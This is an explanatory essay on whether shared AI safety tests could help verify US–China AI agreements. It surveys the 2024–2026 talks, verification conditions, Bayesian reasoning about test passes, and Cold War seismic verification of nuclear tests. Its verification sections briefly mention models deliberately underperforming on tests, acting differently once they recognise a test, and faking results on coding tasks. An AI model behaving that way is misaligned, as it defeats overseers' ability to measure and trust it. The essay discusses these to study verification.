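# Can shared AI safety tests support agreements between the United States and China?

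## Safety tests, verification and the US–China talks

In an AI safety test, people give a model questions or tasks to find out whether it could help someone build a weapon, break into a computer network or do other serious harm. Companies test their own models, and university groups and government institutes also run tests. The results are usually scores. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have held official talks about AI risks on and off since 2024. Some researchers have suggested that the two governments agree on a set of tests and each report how its models scored, so that each could see whether the other was keeping its promises. How much an agreement could rely on such scores depends partly on what the tests measure and partly on what the two governments are willing to discuss.

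### What the tests measure

An evaluation is any structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is an evaluation that uses a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule to compare models. Many evaluations are not benchmarks. For example, a team of biologists might spend two weeks following a plan to get laboratory instructions out of one model, then write a report with no score.

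Many safety tests concern safeguards, the training and filters developers use to try to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Training changes the model itself so that it tends to decline them. A filter is a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks harmful ones, so a copy of the model running elsewhere may not have it.

For example, a tester might ask a model to write an email that appears to come from the reader's bank and tricks the reader into handing over a password. The answer scores 1 if it contains an email that a fraudster could send as it stands, and 0 if the model declines or writes something useless. A person scores the answers or, when there are thousands, a second AI model does (an automated judge). If the benchmark has 200 requests of this sort and the model gives usable help with 30, its compliance rate is 15%.

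The 15% figure is imprecise. If the 200 requests are a random sample of everything a fraudster might ask, the standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily lie anywhere between 10% and 20%. The scoring rule matters more, because models do not give the same answer every time and a fraudster who is refused can ask again. If each try had an independent 15% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeded would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Real tries are not independent, since some requests fail every time, so the actual figure would be lower. Two governments could still accurately report 15% and 60% for the same model if one counted only the first try and the other counted repeated tries.

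The email item is a safeguard test because it measures what the model refuses to do. To test capability, or what the model can do, in the same area, testers might build a copy of a company network with a known flaw, hide a string of random characters in a locked file, and tell the model to find it. The model scores 1 for the exact string and 0 for anything else. A model that refuses to try therefore gets the same score as one that can't break in, so testers prefer a version with its safeguards switched off, if the developer will provide one.

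Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. For example, testers might give a model a programming task that it cannot honestly complete but could easily fake, then count how often it fakes the result and how often it tells the user about the problem.

An agreement between governments would have to specify whether it relied on tests of safeguards, capability or behaviour. A promise not to release models that help amateurs make a pathogen mainly concerns safeguards. A promise to notify the other side before building a model able to attack power grids concerns capability, so a model's refusal of harmful requests would not show that a government had kept it. A promise to keep AI "under human control", a phrase that comes up repeatedly in the talks, is partly about behaviour and partly about matters outside the model, such as who has authority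 to switch it off.

### Verification and confidence-building

Verification means gathering evidence that another party is keeping an agreement, chiefly by detecting violations. A government that intends to cheat will hand over the same paperwork as an honest one, so evidence helps with verification only to the extent that a cheating government would have trouble producing it.

A confidence-building measure is an exchange that reduces suspicion without proving compliance. For example, two armies might tell each other about their exercises in advance. They don't learn how many tanks the other side owns, but they are less likely to mistake an exercise for an invasion.

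AI tests could serve as confidence-building measures or as verification. If officials from the two countries explained to each other how their institutes test models, that would be a confidence-building measure. A score that one government reported for its own model would also be one if the other government could not check which model was tested and under what conditions. If it could check, the score might start to count as verification.

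### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai. The two governments held their first formal meeting on the subject in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement, started no common project and wrote no rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a May 2026 newsletter post reviewing both official summaries. US officials called the discussion "candid and constructive", and Chinese officials called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The US delegation raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese delegation objected to US restrictions on China's AI industry, including export controls on chips.

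The two governments sent different kinds of officials to Geneva. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, with senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China, with support from technical ministries. Geopolitechs takes this to mean that China treated the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while US officials wanted a specialist channel for managing risk. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say that the Geneva meeting stalled, and they want both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts in future. That seems right for talks about testing, because a diplomat who covers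 North America is not well placed to settle technical details such as how many attempts a model gets at a task.

The two sides also differed over wording. China wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, with rules and standards based on broad consensus. US officials seemed wary of the terms "rules" and "standards" and preferred to speak of building "global consensus". This difference is relevant to a shared test suite, meaning a set of evaluations that two or more countries agree to run in the same way, because such a suite is a standard.

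Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima in November 2024. Afterwards the White House announced that they had agreed that people, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries had confirmed the principle at leader level, and the newsletter aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks with leading to it. The understanding was more specific than anything that came out of Geneva. But safety tests have almost no bearing on it, because it concerns who gives the order to fire, and a model would get the same score on any benchmark whether or not a human had to approve the launch.

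The two governments held no further formal discussion of AI risk for two years after Geneva. According to Geopolitechs, the US government was lukewarm about a safety dialogue after Donald Trump returned to office, and its dealings with China on AI centred on chip exports and computing power.

### Beijing, New York and Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and on 19 May Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. The state news agency Xinhua's two-paragraph report of the announcement, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), contains no agenda.

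The White House had made no formal announcement by then, so the American account comes from interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices, in particular to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He also described a sudden jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos model and predicted similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. Trump sounded less enthusiastic, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing".

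Expectations in China were broader and vaguer. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance* quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who thought the talks might cover more than they did in 2024, including AI's effects on society, such as youth employment. Safety tests could inform a discussion of which models a terrorist could misuse, but not one about youth employment.

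On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi's state visit. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He presented it as a move from "opaque to more transparency" between the world's first and second AI powers. Xinhua mentioned issues "relating to AI" but gave no specifics, according to *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

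Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the two AI arrangements that now exist between the governments: a standing dialogue and a channel for telling each other about incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might help keep disputes from escalating.

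Both governments published a list of results. AI is the seventh of eight items in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The ministry wrote that the two sides had agreed to establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, that the next exchange would take place in November 2026, and that there would be a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House published its list as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes the AI passages from both lists, and they match almost clause for clause. One minor difference is that the White House put the next exchange "by" November, while the ministry put it "in" November.

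The important difference between the White House text and the Chinese list is the name they use for the technology. The White House text refers to a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has been promoting "super intelligence" instead. According to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House listed the two presidents' agreement to use the new term among the results.

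In ordinary technical usage, "superintelligence" means a system far more capable than people, while "AI" covers everything from chatbots to the software in a car. A literal reader could therefore reach very different conclusions about which incidents call for a warning, depending on the term used. The difference in wording may only reflect a president's preference, and ChinaTechNews treats the two terms as synonyms. Shared tests might at least supply a common vocabulary. After the September summit, the two governments did not even have a common name for their own dialogue.

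Neither passage has anything in it about testing.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent put testing on the official record on 10 November, in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York non-profit. Previewing the coming summit in Shenzhen, he said that the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. The Reuters report of the speech, carried in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), also quotes his warning that there should be "no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

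The exchange of practices mentioned in that sentence could be quite limited. In the bank-email example, American officials might explain that they use a few hundred requests, allow ten tries at each and have an automated judge grade the answers, and Chinese officials might describe their own routine in return. Neither side would have to hand over the requests themselves, adopt the other's method, report a score or let foreign experts run anything. This would be a confidence-building measure, and possibly a useful one, because governments that know how each other test can at least notice when their numbers are not comparable. Agreeing on a shared test suite would be a further step, and checking the results would be another step beyond that.

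It was also one side's expectation. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) correctly noted that China's public summary did not list pre-release testing as a subject of the dialogue. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the summary dates from September, more than six weeks before Bessent spoke, and the White House passage from the same weekend did not list testing either. What China published afterwards is better evidence.

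Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during that year's APEC summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report does not mention testing, which an American cabinet member had publicly put on the agenda nine days earlier. Official Chinese summaries are short and leave out a great deal, so the omission does not amount to a refusal. But the only public evidence for the exchange of testing practices is one American official's statement.

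The two presidents' general positions make this odder. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told the APEC leaders the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology. Xi had called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July. The United States therefore objects to international rules although it talks about exchanging test methods, while China asks for common technical standards but has not mentioned tests. An optimistic reading is that these positions complement each other, but the two governments may also have quite different things in mind.

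The Shenzhen meeting did produce one new claim of agreement, again from Bessent. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, contains two versions of the commitment from the same interview. The broad version involves humans in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, while the narrow one says only that no "major military operation" begins without a human. A drone that picks its own target during a battle would violate the broad version but might well be allowed under the narrow one.

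Xinhua's account of the meeting includes neither version, only Xi's general remark about human control. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The difficulty with the 2024 nuclear understanding also applies here, on a larger scale, because whether a human approves a strike depends on an army's procedures and cannot be determined from a benchmark score.

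Bessent said in the same interview that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", but the two countries were competing on most other things. Four days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. While the two governments were discussing how to test models, Bessent told CNBC that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computer systems.

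### Where the talks stand

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have not agreed on a shared test suite. Their published AI commitments do not require either government to run a particular test, report a score or give the other's experts access to a model.

The United States and China have a dialogue, an incident channel and two understandings about human control of weapons, but the channel is unfinished. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes found nothing in the public statements about who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident or what either government should do after an alert. The dialogue's next exchange was due in November. The governments had announced no separate date for it by the 17th, and neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a session taking place.

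Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects the main unresolved issues there to be tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce, and its report mentions no plans for AI testing.

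## What a test result would have to prove in an agreement

No agreement between the two governments depends on a test yet, so theory is the best guide to what such a test would involve. Suppose each had promised to keep off the market any model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and a Chinese institute reported that a new Chinese model had passed the agreed test. American officials would want to know whether the institute had tested the model the company was about to release, and whether the test could distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. The company would not send them a copy to check unless it planned to publish the model anyway, because anyone with a copy can use it. The Americans might be just as reluctant to share their own test questions, since a good set of questions about pathogens is partly a guide to making them.

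### Three conditions for a useful result

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets out three conditions a test would have to meet. The model tested must be the model of interest, for instance the one a company has released. Both sides must be able to keep their secrets, chiefly the tester's questions and the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. The test must also measure the property the agreement is about.

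They call identifying the model and protecting secrets "nearly solved in theory", at least for basic tests. To identify a model, a computer can calculate a short string, called a hash, from the model's files. The hash changes if anyone alters even one number in the model, so if the hash from the test matches the hash from the model in use, the tester had the right model. To protect secrets, the two sides could put the model and the questions into a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs agreed code and can provide evidence of what it ran.

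Scher and Thiergart worry that a well-funded government could break into the chips' protected area, and they think a fix could take years if the flaws in existing chips can't be repaired. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, likewise expected that attackers could get past the versions of this protection available in 2025.

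Developers often change a model between the outside test and the release, and a hash shows only whether two models are identical. A minor repair and the removal of all the safeguards would both produce a mismatch. Scher and Thiergart suggest a tamper-resistant record of changes, which might let a tester confirm that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. That would help, although even a slight change can weaken safeguards.

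Scher and Thiergart are much less hopeful about measuring the right thing, and think it may be impossible to prove that testers have seen the full ability of a sufficiently advanced model. Testers may not know which dangers to look for. They may also fail at elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do, because they lack time, access or a technique that somebody discovers a month later. A developer may make the model underperform on purpose, or the model may do so itself. Better chips would not solve these problems, so two governments could build a test that leaked nothing and ran on the right model, and still learn very little from the score.

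Without secure chips, inspectors could watch the other side run its tests, though this would expose some secrets. Intelligence agencies could look for signs that a country was using far more capable models than the ones it had submitted, but Scher and Thiergart note that AI research and hacking, two of the most worrying uses, may be hard to spot from outside. They also list self-reported scores, the easiest method to set up, but say that such scores provide very little confidence on their own.

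A test that met all three conditions would still cover only part of what an agreement needs. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four jobs: confirming that the other side's declarations about its computing are accurate, that its declared models have the properties the agreement requires, that its known data centres are not doing large amounts of undeclared work, and that it has no secret data centres. Testing models helps only with the second. A government that wanted to cheat would do so where inspectors were least likely to catch it, so the overall chance of detection would be roughly the chance at that weakest point. If a test caught 90% of offending models but inspectors had only a 10% chance of finding a secret data centre, they would catch a careful violator about 10% of the time.

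Baker and colleagues give three reasons why it isn't enough for each government to test the other's public products, though this might seem simpler because anyone can open an account. Such tests miss models that a government uses privately, for example to run cyberattacks. A dishonest company might recognise the tester from an internet address or the style of the questions, and behave well only during the test. And outsiders who find weak safeguards can't tell whether someone removed them or they never worked, which matters if the agreement punishes bad faith more severely than incompetence.

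### What tests could show about four kinds of promise

Suppose the two governments agreed to limit a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks, by setting a maximum score for any model on a test of it. A high score would be strong evidence of a violation if the model had not seen the answers in advance, but a low score would be much weaker evidence of compliance. A capable model can still score low if it refuses the tasks, if testers fail to draw out its full ability, or if it deliberately underperforms. The limit would also give developers, who normally want high scores, a reason to want low ones, which are far easier to fake.

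A ceiling also makes it hard to protect secrets. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of advanced models. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the benchmark is classified because its thresholds could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations, offensive and defensive. The United States could hardly put that benchmark into a shared test suite. Baker and colleagues also expect any ceiling to be temporary, because better chips and more efficient methods will eventually bring any fixed level of ability within easy reach. They therefore see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models while countries prepare defences.

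Tests are better suited to checking a minimum standard of safeguards, such as a promise that every released model will refuse nearly all requests for help with pathogens. The safeguards that matter are those in the public product, so foreign testers can at least try it themselves. A single successful request reveals a weakness in the safeguards, but even if all the testers' attempts fail, other people may still succeed with methods the testers didn't try.

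Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. A foreign tester can therefore test the exact model at home, with no doubt about which model it is and no need for either side to reveal anything. But anyone who downloads the model can also remove its safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander write that almost all of China's models are open in this way, and that keeping such models secure after release is an unsolved technical problem. A shared safeguards test could give the same 99% refusal rate to a typical Chinese model and to an American model that people can reach only through the company's website, but that result would be weaker evidence of safety for the Chinese model.

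Rules about behaviour are harder to test. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries might train their models to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to help anyone break an international treaty. A tester could put a model through 1,000 situations that tempted it to break the rule. If it never did, the tester could be 95% confident that the true rate of violations was below about 0.3%. But a model that faced a million such situations a day could still break the rule up to 3,000 times a day.

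Even that estimate assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, said US–China technical exchanges could cover systems that may act differently once they recognise a test, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Scher and Thiergart advise against relying on current tests for promises about behaviour, because they think testers cannot yet measure what a model is inclined to do and developers could easily corrupt the results.

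Human control of military decisions depends mostly on an army's procedures, so a test could show little more than whether a model waits for authorisation in a simulated command system. Inspectors would learn more from interviews and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments might instead limit the military data used to train large models, but they concede that small models, which their methods may miss, are often good enough for narrow military tasks. Sun Chenghao is doubtful about any military transparency in the near term. Sun argues that nuclear weapons are too sensitive for it and that the two sides should first deepen agreement on principles, in an essay for Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy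 (CISS).

An agreement on principles may not need a test, because verification matters most for promises that a government would be tempted to break. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its 2024 statement on nuclear weapons conditional on what the other did. Each already thought that humans should stay in charge, and the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it.

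### How much a pass should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. In an example with invented numbers, American officials think there is an 80% chance that China is complying with an agreement. A compliant party passes the agreed test 90% of the time and fails the rest of the time because of noise or an overly strict threshold. The test catches a violator half the time.

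Imagine 1,000 situations like this one. In 800 of them the other side is complying, and it passes in 720. In the remaining 200 it is cheating, and it passes in 100. There are 820 passes altogether, of which 720 are honest:

P(complying, given a pass) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.72 / 0.82 ≈ 88%

So a pass raises the officials' belief from 80% to about 88%. If violators learn to manipulate the test so that it catches only 20% of them, 160 of the 200 violators pass, and the officials' belief after a pass is 0.72 / 0.88, or about 82%. The two governments might have spent a year negotiating a test that raises that belief by only two percentage points.

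A fail on the manipulated test would also be less informative. It would lower belief in compliance only to 67%, compared with 44% for the better test, because 80 of the 120 failures would come from compliant parties. A government that imposed sanctions after every fail would therefore punish a compliant party two times out of three. Baker and colleagues recommend increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings, starting with a request for clarification and going on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary halt at particular data centres, and partial penalties.

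The starting belief of 80% is high for two rivals, so the table below also shows results for officials who put the chance of compliance at no more than 50%.

| Belief before the test | Share of violators caught | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 88% | 44% |
| 80% | 20% | 82% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 64% | 17% |
| 50% | 20% | 53% | 33% |

The value of a pass as evidence depends on how much likelier a compliant party is to pass than a violator. In the first case the ratio is 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. After manipulation it is 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. If a violator can always submit a clean model in place of the offending one, the ratio falls to 1 and a pass is no evidence of compliance, because the clean model passes 90% of the time, just as a compliant party's model does. Even if the violator swapped the model in only three cases out of four, the test would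 catch it 50% of the time when it submitted the offending model and 10% of the time, by accident, when it submitted the clean one. The overall rate is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10%, or 20%. Failing to confirm which model is being tested could therefore, by itself, account for the example's entire drop in detection from 50% to 20%.

Repeating the test helps if the repeats are independent. Three passes on the better test would then multiply the odds of compliance by 1.8 three times, raising the officials' confidence in compliance from 80% to about 96%. But a trick that beats the test once will probably beat it again, and in that case the second and third passes add very little evidence, so using three different tests would be better than repeating the same one.

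*Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) includes a case study that uses a more elaborate version of this arithmetic to model a weapons inspection, such as one that checks whether a country has made a weapon inoperable. For AI tests, the main difficulty is that nobody knows how often a given test would catch a government that was trying to beat it. An official who thought the 50% and 20% figures were equally likely would use a detection rate of 35%, and would end up at about 85% after a pass. Still, a test with a mediocre detection rate may be worth having as a deterrent, because a government might not risk a 50% chance of exposure.

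### What rivals could safely work on together

To improve those odds, American and Chinese experts would have to work on testing together, and one side might learn something that made its models more dangerous. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered four risks of joint work. It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a rival a chance to do harm, such as by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They assessed four areas of research against these risks by argument rather than experiment, and judged verification methods and shared protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations.

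Verification research was judged favorably because it usually confirms or refutes an existing claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Checking that claim need not teach anyone to build a better model. But a country that helped write the checking software could sabotage it by leaving itself a secret way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in the open and paying people who find flaws. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as those for reporting incidents, and mostly consist of what both sides already know.

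Evaluations are riskier because elicitation techniques, which testers can use to bring out a model's best performance, also work outside the test. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This improved results on many tasks, and developers have since built it into some of their products. A precise test of a dangerous ability also gives a developer who wants that ability a target. And if the two sides test models together, each may get privileged access to the other's models and equipment.

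Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can fairly safely share tests for false or biased answers, general-purpose testing software, and research on why benchmark scores can mislead. But a security agreement would probably be about pathogens or cyberattacks, so it would have the least need for the tests that are safest to share. Better methods in the safer areas might still carry over to tests for those threats.

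### Proposals for talks about testing

Most published proposals for the US–China dialogue would require much less than verification. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own models for its own reasons, whatever the other does. The two would share what they know about emerging threats and about testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or escaping human control. Sheehan would judge each technique by whether it adds more safety than capability. One that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary. If technical details were too risky to share, experts from the two countries could discuss broader approaches to testing.

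Under this plan, neither side would rely on the other's results, so neither would need to prove which model it had tested. The plan could also help with measuring the right thing, which is difficult for both countries and is the condition that Scher and Thiergart consider furthest from solved. Sheehan adds that talks can build confidence in the other side's understanding of the risks, though not in its intentions. American officials could not trust a Chinese promise to test for a danger, but they would soon notice whether their counterparts had thought seriously about it. That seems right about competence, but competence is poor evidence of compliance, because a government that knows how to test models well also knows how to make a model pass a test it should fail.

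MacCarthy and Schonander adopt Sheehan's approach. They propose that experts meet regularly to exchange testing protocols and methods of red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The experts would start with a short list of risks: cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and errors serious enough to damage critical infrastructure. MacCarthy and Schonander insist that this dialogue should not be a negotiation, and neither side would owe the other anything in return. They contrast this with the aims of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. A limit on capabilities is a ceiling, so McGuire's agreements would need tests that met all three conditions. MacCarthy and Schonander's exchange of methods only has to meet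 one, protecting secrets, which is easier when each expert can decide what to leave out.

Some people who have negotiated with China expect little even from modest talks. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, asked seven former US officials and six people from the unofficial expert dialogues to rate twelve possible topics for feasibility and value. The former officials rated only two topics as more than 50% feasible: nuclear risk, and using new models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The dialogue participants were more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics included chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, and non-state actors. The sample was small and came from Kimmel's own contacts and referrals, but the former officials had seen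 such talks fail.

Kimmel recommends starting with the most tractable subjects and with easy exchanges of information, then building up. Testing fits this plan fairly well, because the two governments' interests mostly agree on biological misuse and experts can discuss methods. But neither of the topics the former officials thought most feasible requires comparing scores. For example, both countries can check whether a flaw in open-source software has been fixed by reading the code.

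Kimmel also recalls the 2015 agreement in which the two governments promised not to support cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent" of helping their own companies. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement was short-lived. No technology can make a promise about intent pass the third condition, because there is nothing to measure. Terms such as "secure and controllable", which Xi used in Shanghai in July, pose a similar danger. Kimmel notes that they can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology from foreigners. Writing test questions together might expose the difference early, since the two sides would have to decide which answers counted as failures.

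Chinese scholars have also asked for exchanges on testing, in some ways more explicitly than either government. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, used the centre's June collection to call for joint discussions of evaluation and safety testing. In September, Xiao (2026) went further in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, seeing room for the two countries to converge on evaluation methods and on what they expect developers to test before release, and for a joint technical working group that meets regularly. CISS and Brookings have laid some groundwork, holding 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019 and producing three reports on AI terminology.

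Converging on test methods is more ambitious than exchanging them. It would bring the two countries closer to a shared test suite, and so to numbers they could compare. Each country would still test its own models, however. Xiao's stated aims are to manage shared risks, reduce misunderstandings and build "technical confidence".

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the exchange to be reciprocal. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the aisafetychina newsletter's summary of views published around the May summit, Cai's list of things to share includes evaluation methods and red-teaming. But Cai says China would not accept being "folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States had defined alone. This demand is reasonable, but it makes the tests harder to use as proof. China would presumably want to see and help write any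 test that could count against it, and Baker and colleagues point out that showing a test to the inspected party makes it easier for that party to cheat. If the two governments wrote the questions together, both would know the answers. They might instead agree on the types of question and each keep their own examples secret, but then each would have to trust that the other's examples were fair.

James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, doubts that the two countries are ready for anything resembling arms control. Asked at a Brookings event in October whether it was a suitable framework, he said "the short answer is no", China Daily reported. He argued that the two countries see the risks differently and that negotiators lack the data they would need. Standards, principles and guidelines seemed more realistic to him. The lack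 of data is a strong objection to using tests for verification, because without a measured detection rate, an official can't say whether a pass should count for eight percentage points or two.

Kimmel writes that some in Washington think China has little reason to give anything up and may use long negotiations to delay change. Kimmel adds that both governments may want to be seen talking while doing nothing. Chinese officials may regard proposals for a deal as a covert way to hold their country back, and be reluctant to offer the transparency that arms control requires. The two countries could still exchange methods despite these suspicions, because each side would lose little if the other were insincere. But an agreement that relied on test results could work only if the results were hard to fake.

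Even sincere governments would need people to run the tests and people with the authority to act on the results, and Asia Society argues that in both countries these are different people. In the United States, the government's main experts are at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with companies but has no power to block a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new director after four days over a previous job at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. In China, several ministries and a network of technical institutes have an interest in the subject, but no body has a clear mandate to assess the risks of advanced models. Asia Society expects the process to take at least a year or two and to produce several loosely connected channels,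 including one for technical evaluation, rather than a single treaty.

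## How weapons agreements used shared measurement

American and Soviet negotiators in the 1980s also lacked data that both sides trusted, although the size of a nuclear explosion is far easier to measure than an AI model. Both countries had promised to keep their underground nuclear tests below a certain size, but each had to estimate the other's explosions with instruments thousands of kilometres away. They resolved their dispute over these estimates in 1988 by letting each other's scientists bury instruments a few metres from a bomb.

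### The 150-kiloton limit

Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in July 1974. From 31 March 1976, it barred underground weapon tests with an explosive energy, or yield, above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Under the treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), each side checked the other with its own "national technical means", mainly seismic stations outside the other's territory. The US Senate did not approve the treaty for 16 years, but both governments said in the meantime that they were keeping to it.

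The limit was loose. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100, but the defence secretary insisted on 150. Seismologists could have monitored any of the three. Both countries also had almost two years before the limit took effect, and the United States used that time to test new warheads at two to seven times the limit.

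Almost immediately, in April 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre started reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. President Jimmy Carter's administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. Through most of the 1980s, the US government publicly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

### Why Soviet explosions looked too big

An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. Seismologists average the strength of the waves at many stations to get a magnitude, M, and then convert it to a yield with a formula:

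M = A + B log q + bias correction

Here q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants calculated from explosions of known size. The Americans had calculated theirs from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy, whereas the rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, is cold and solid and transmits it well. The same bomb therefore produced a stronger signal in Kazakhstan, and without a correction the formula overestimated its yield.

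US scientists had known since the 1960s that the Nevada formula could overestimate explosions in rock that transmits seismic waves well. In 1965 they set off an 80-kiloton explosion called LONGSHOT in Alaska, where the rock, like that at the Soviet test site, transmits waves well, and the formula put it at 300 kilotons. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that estimates of Soviet tests needed a correction, but they recommended only about half of what the data suggested because they wanted to be sure of not underestimating any Soviet explosion. The correction applies on a logarithmic scale, so halving it leaves the square root of the error. For LONGSHOT, this would have reduced the overestimate from a factor of 3.75 to about 1.9, giving a reading of about 155 kilotons. An 80-kiloton test would therefore have appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit.

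The seismic estimates had random error as well as bias. US officials described them as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A country testing at the 150-kiloton limit would therefore seem to exceed it about half the time. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. The agency concluded that the Soviet pattern was consistent with compliance.

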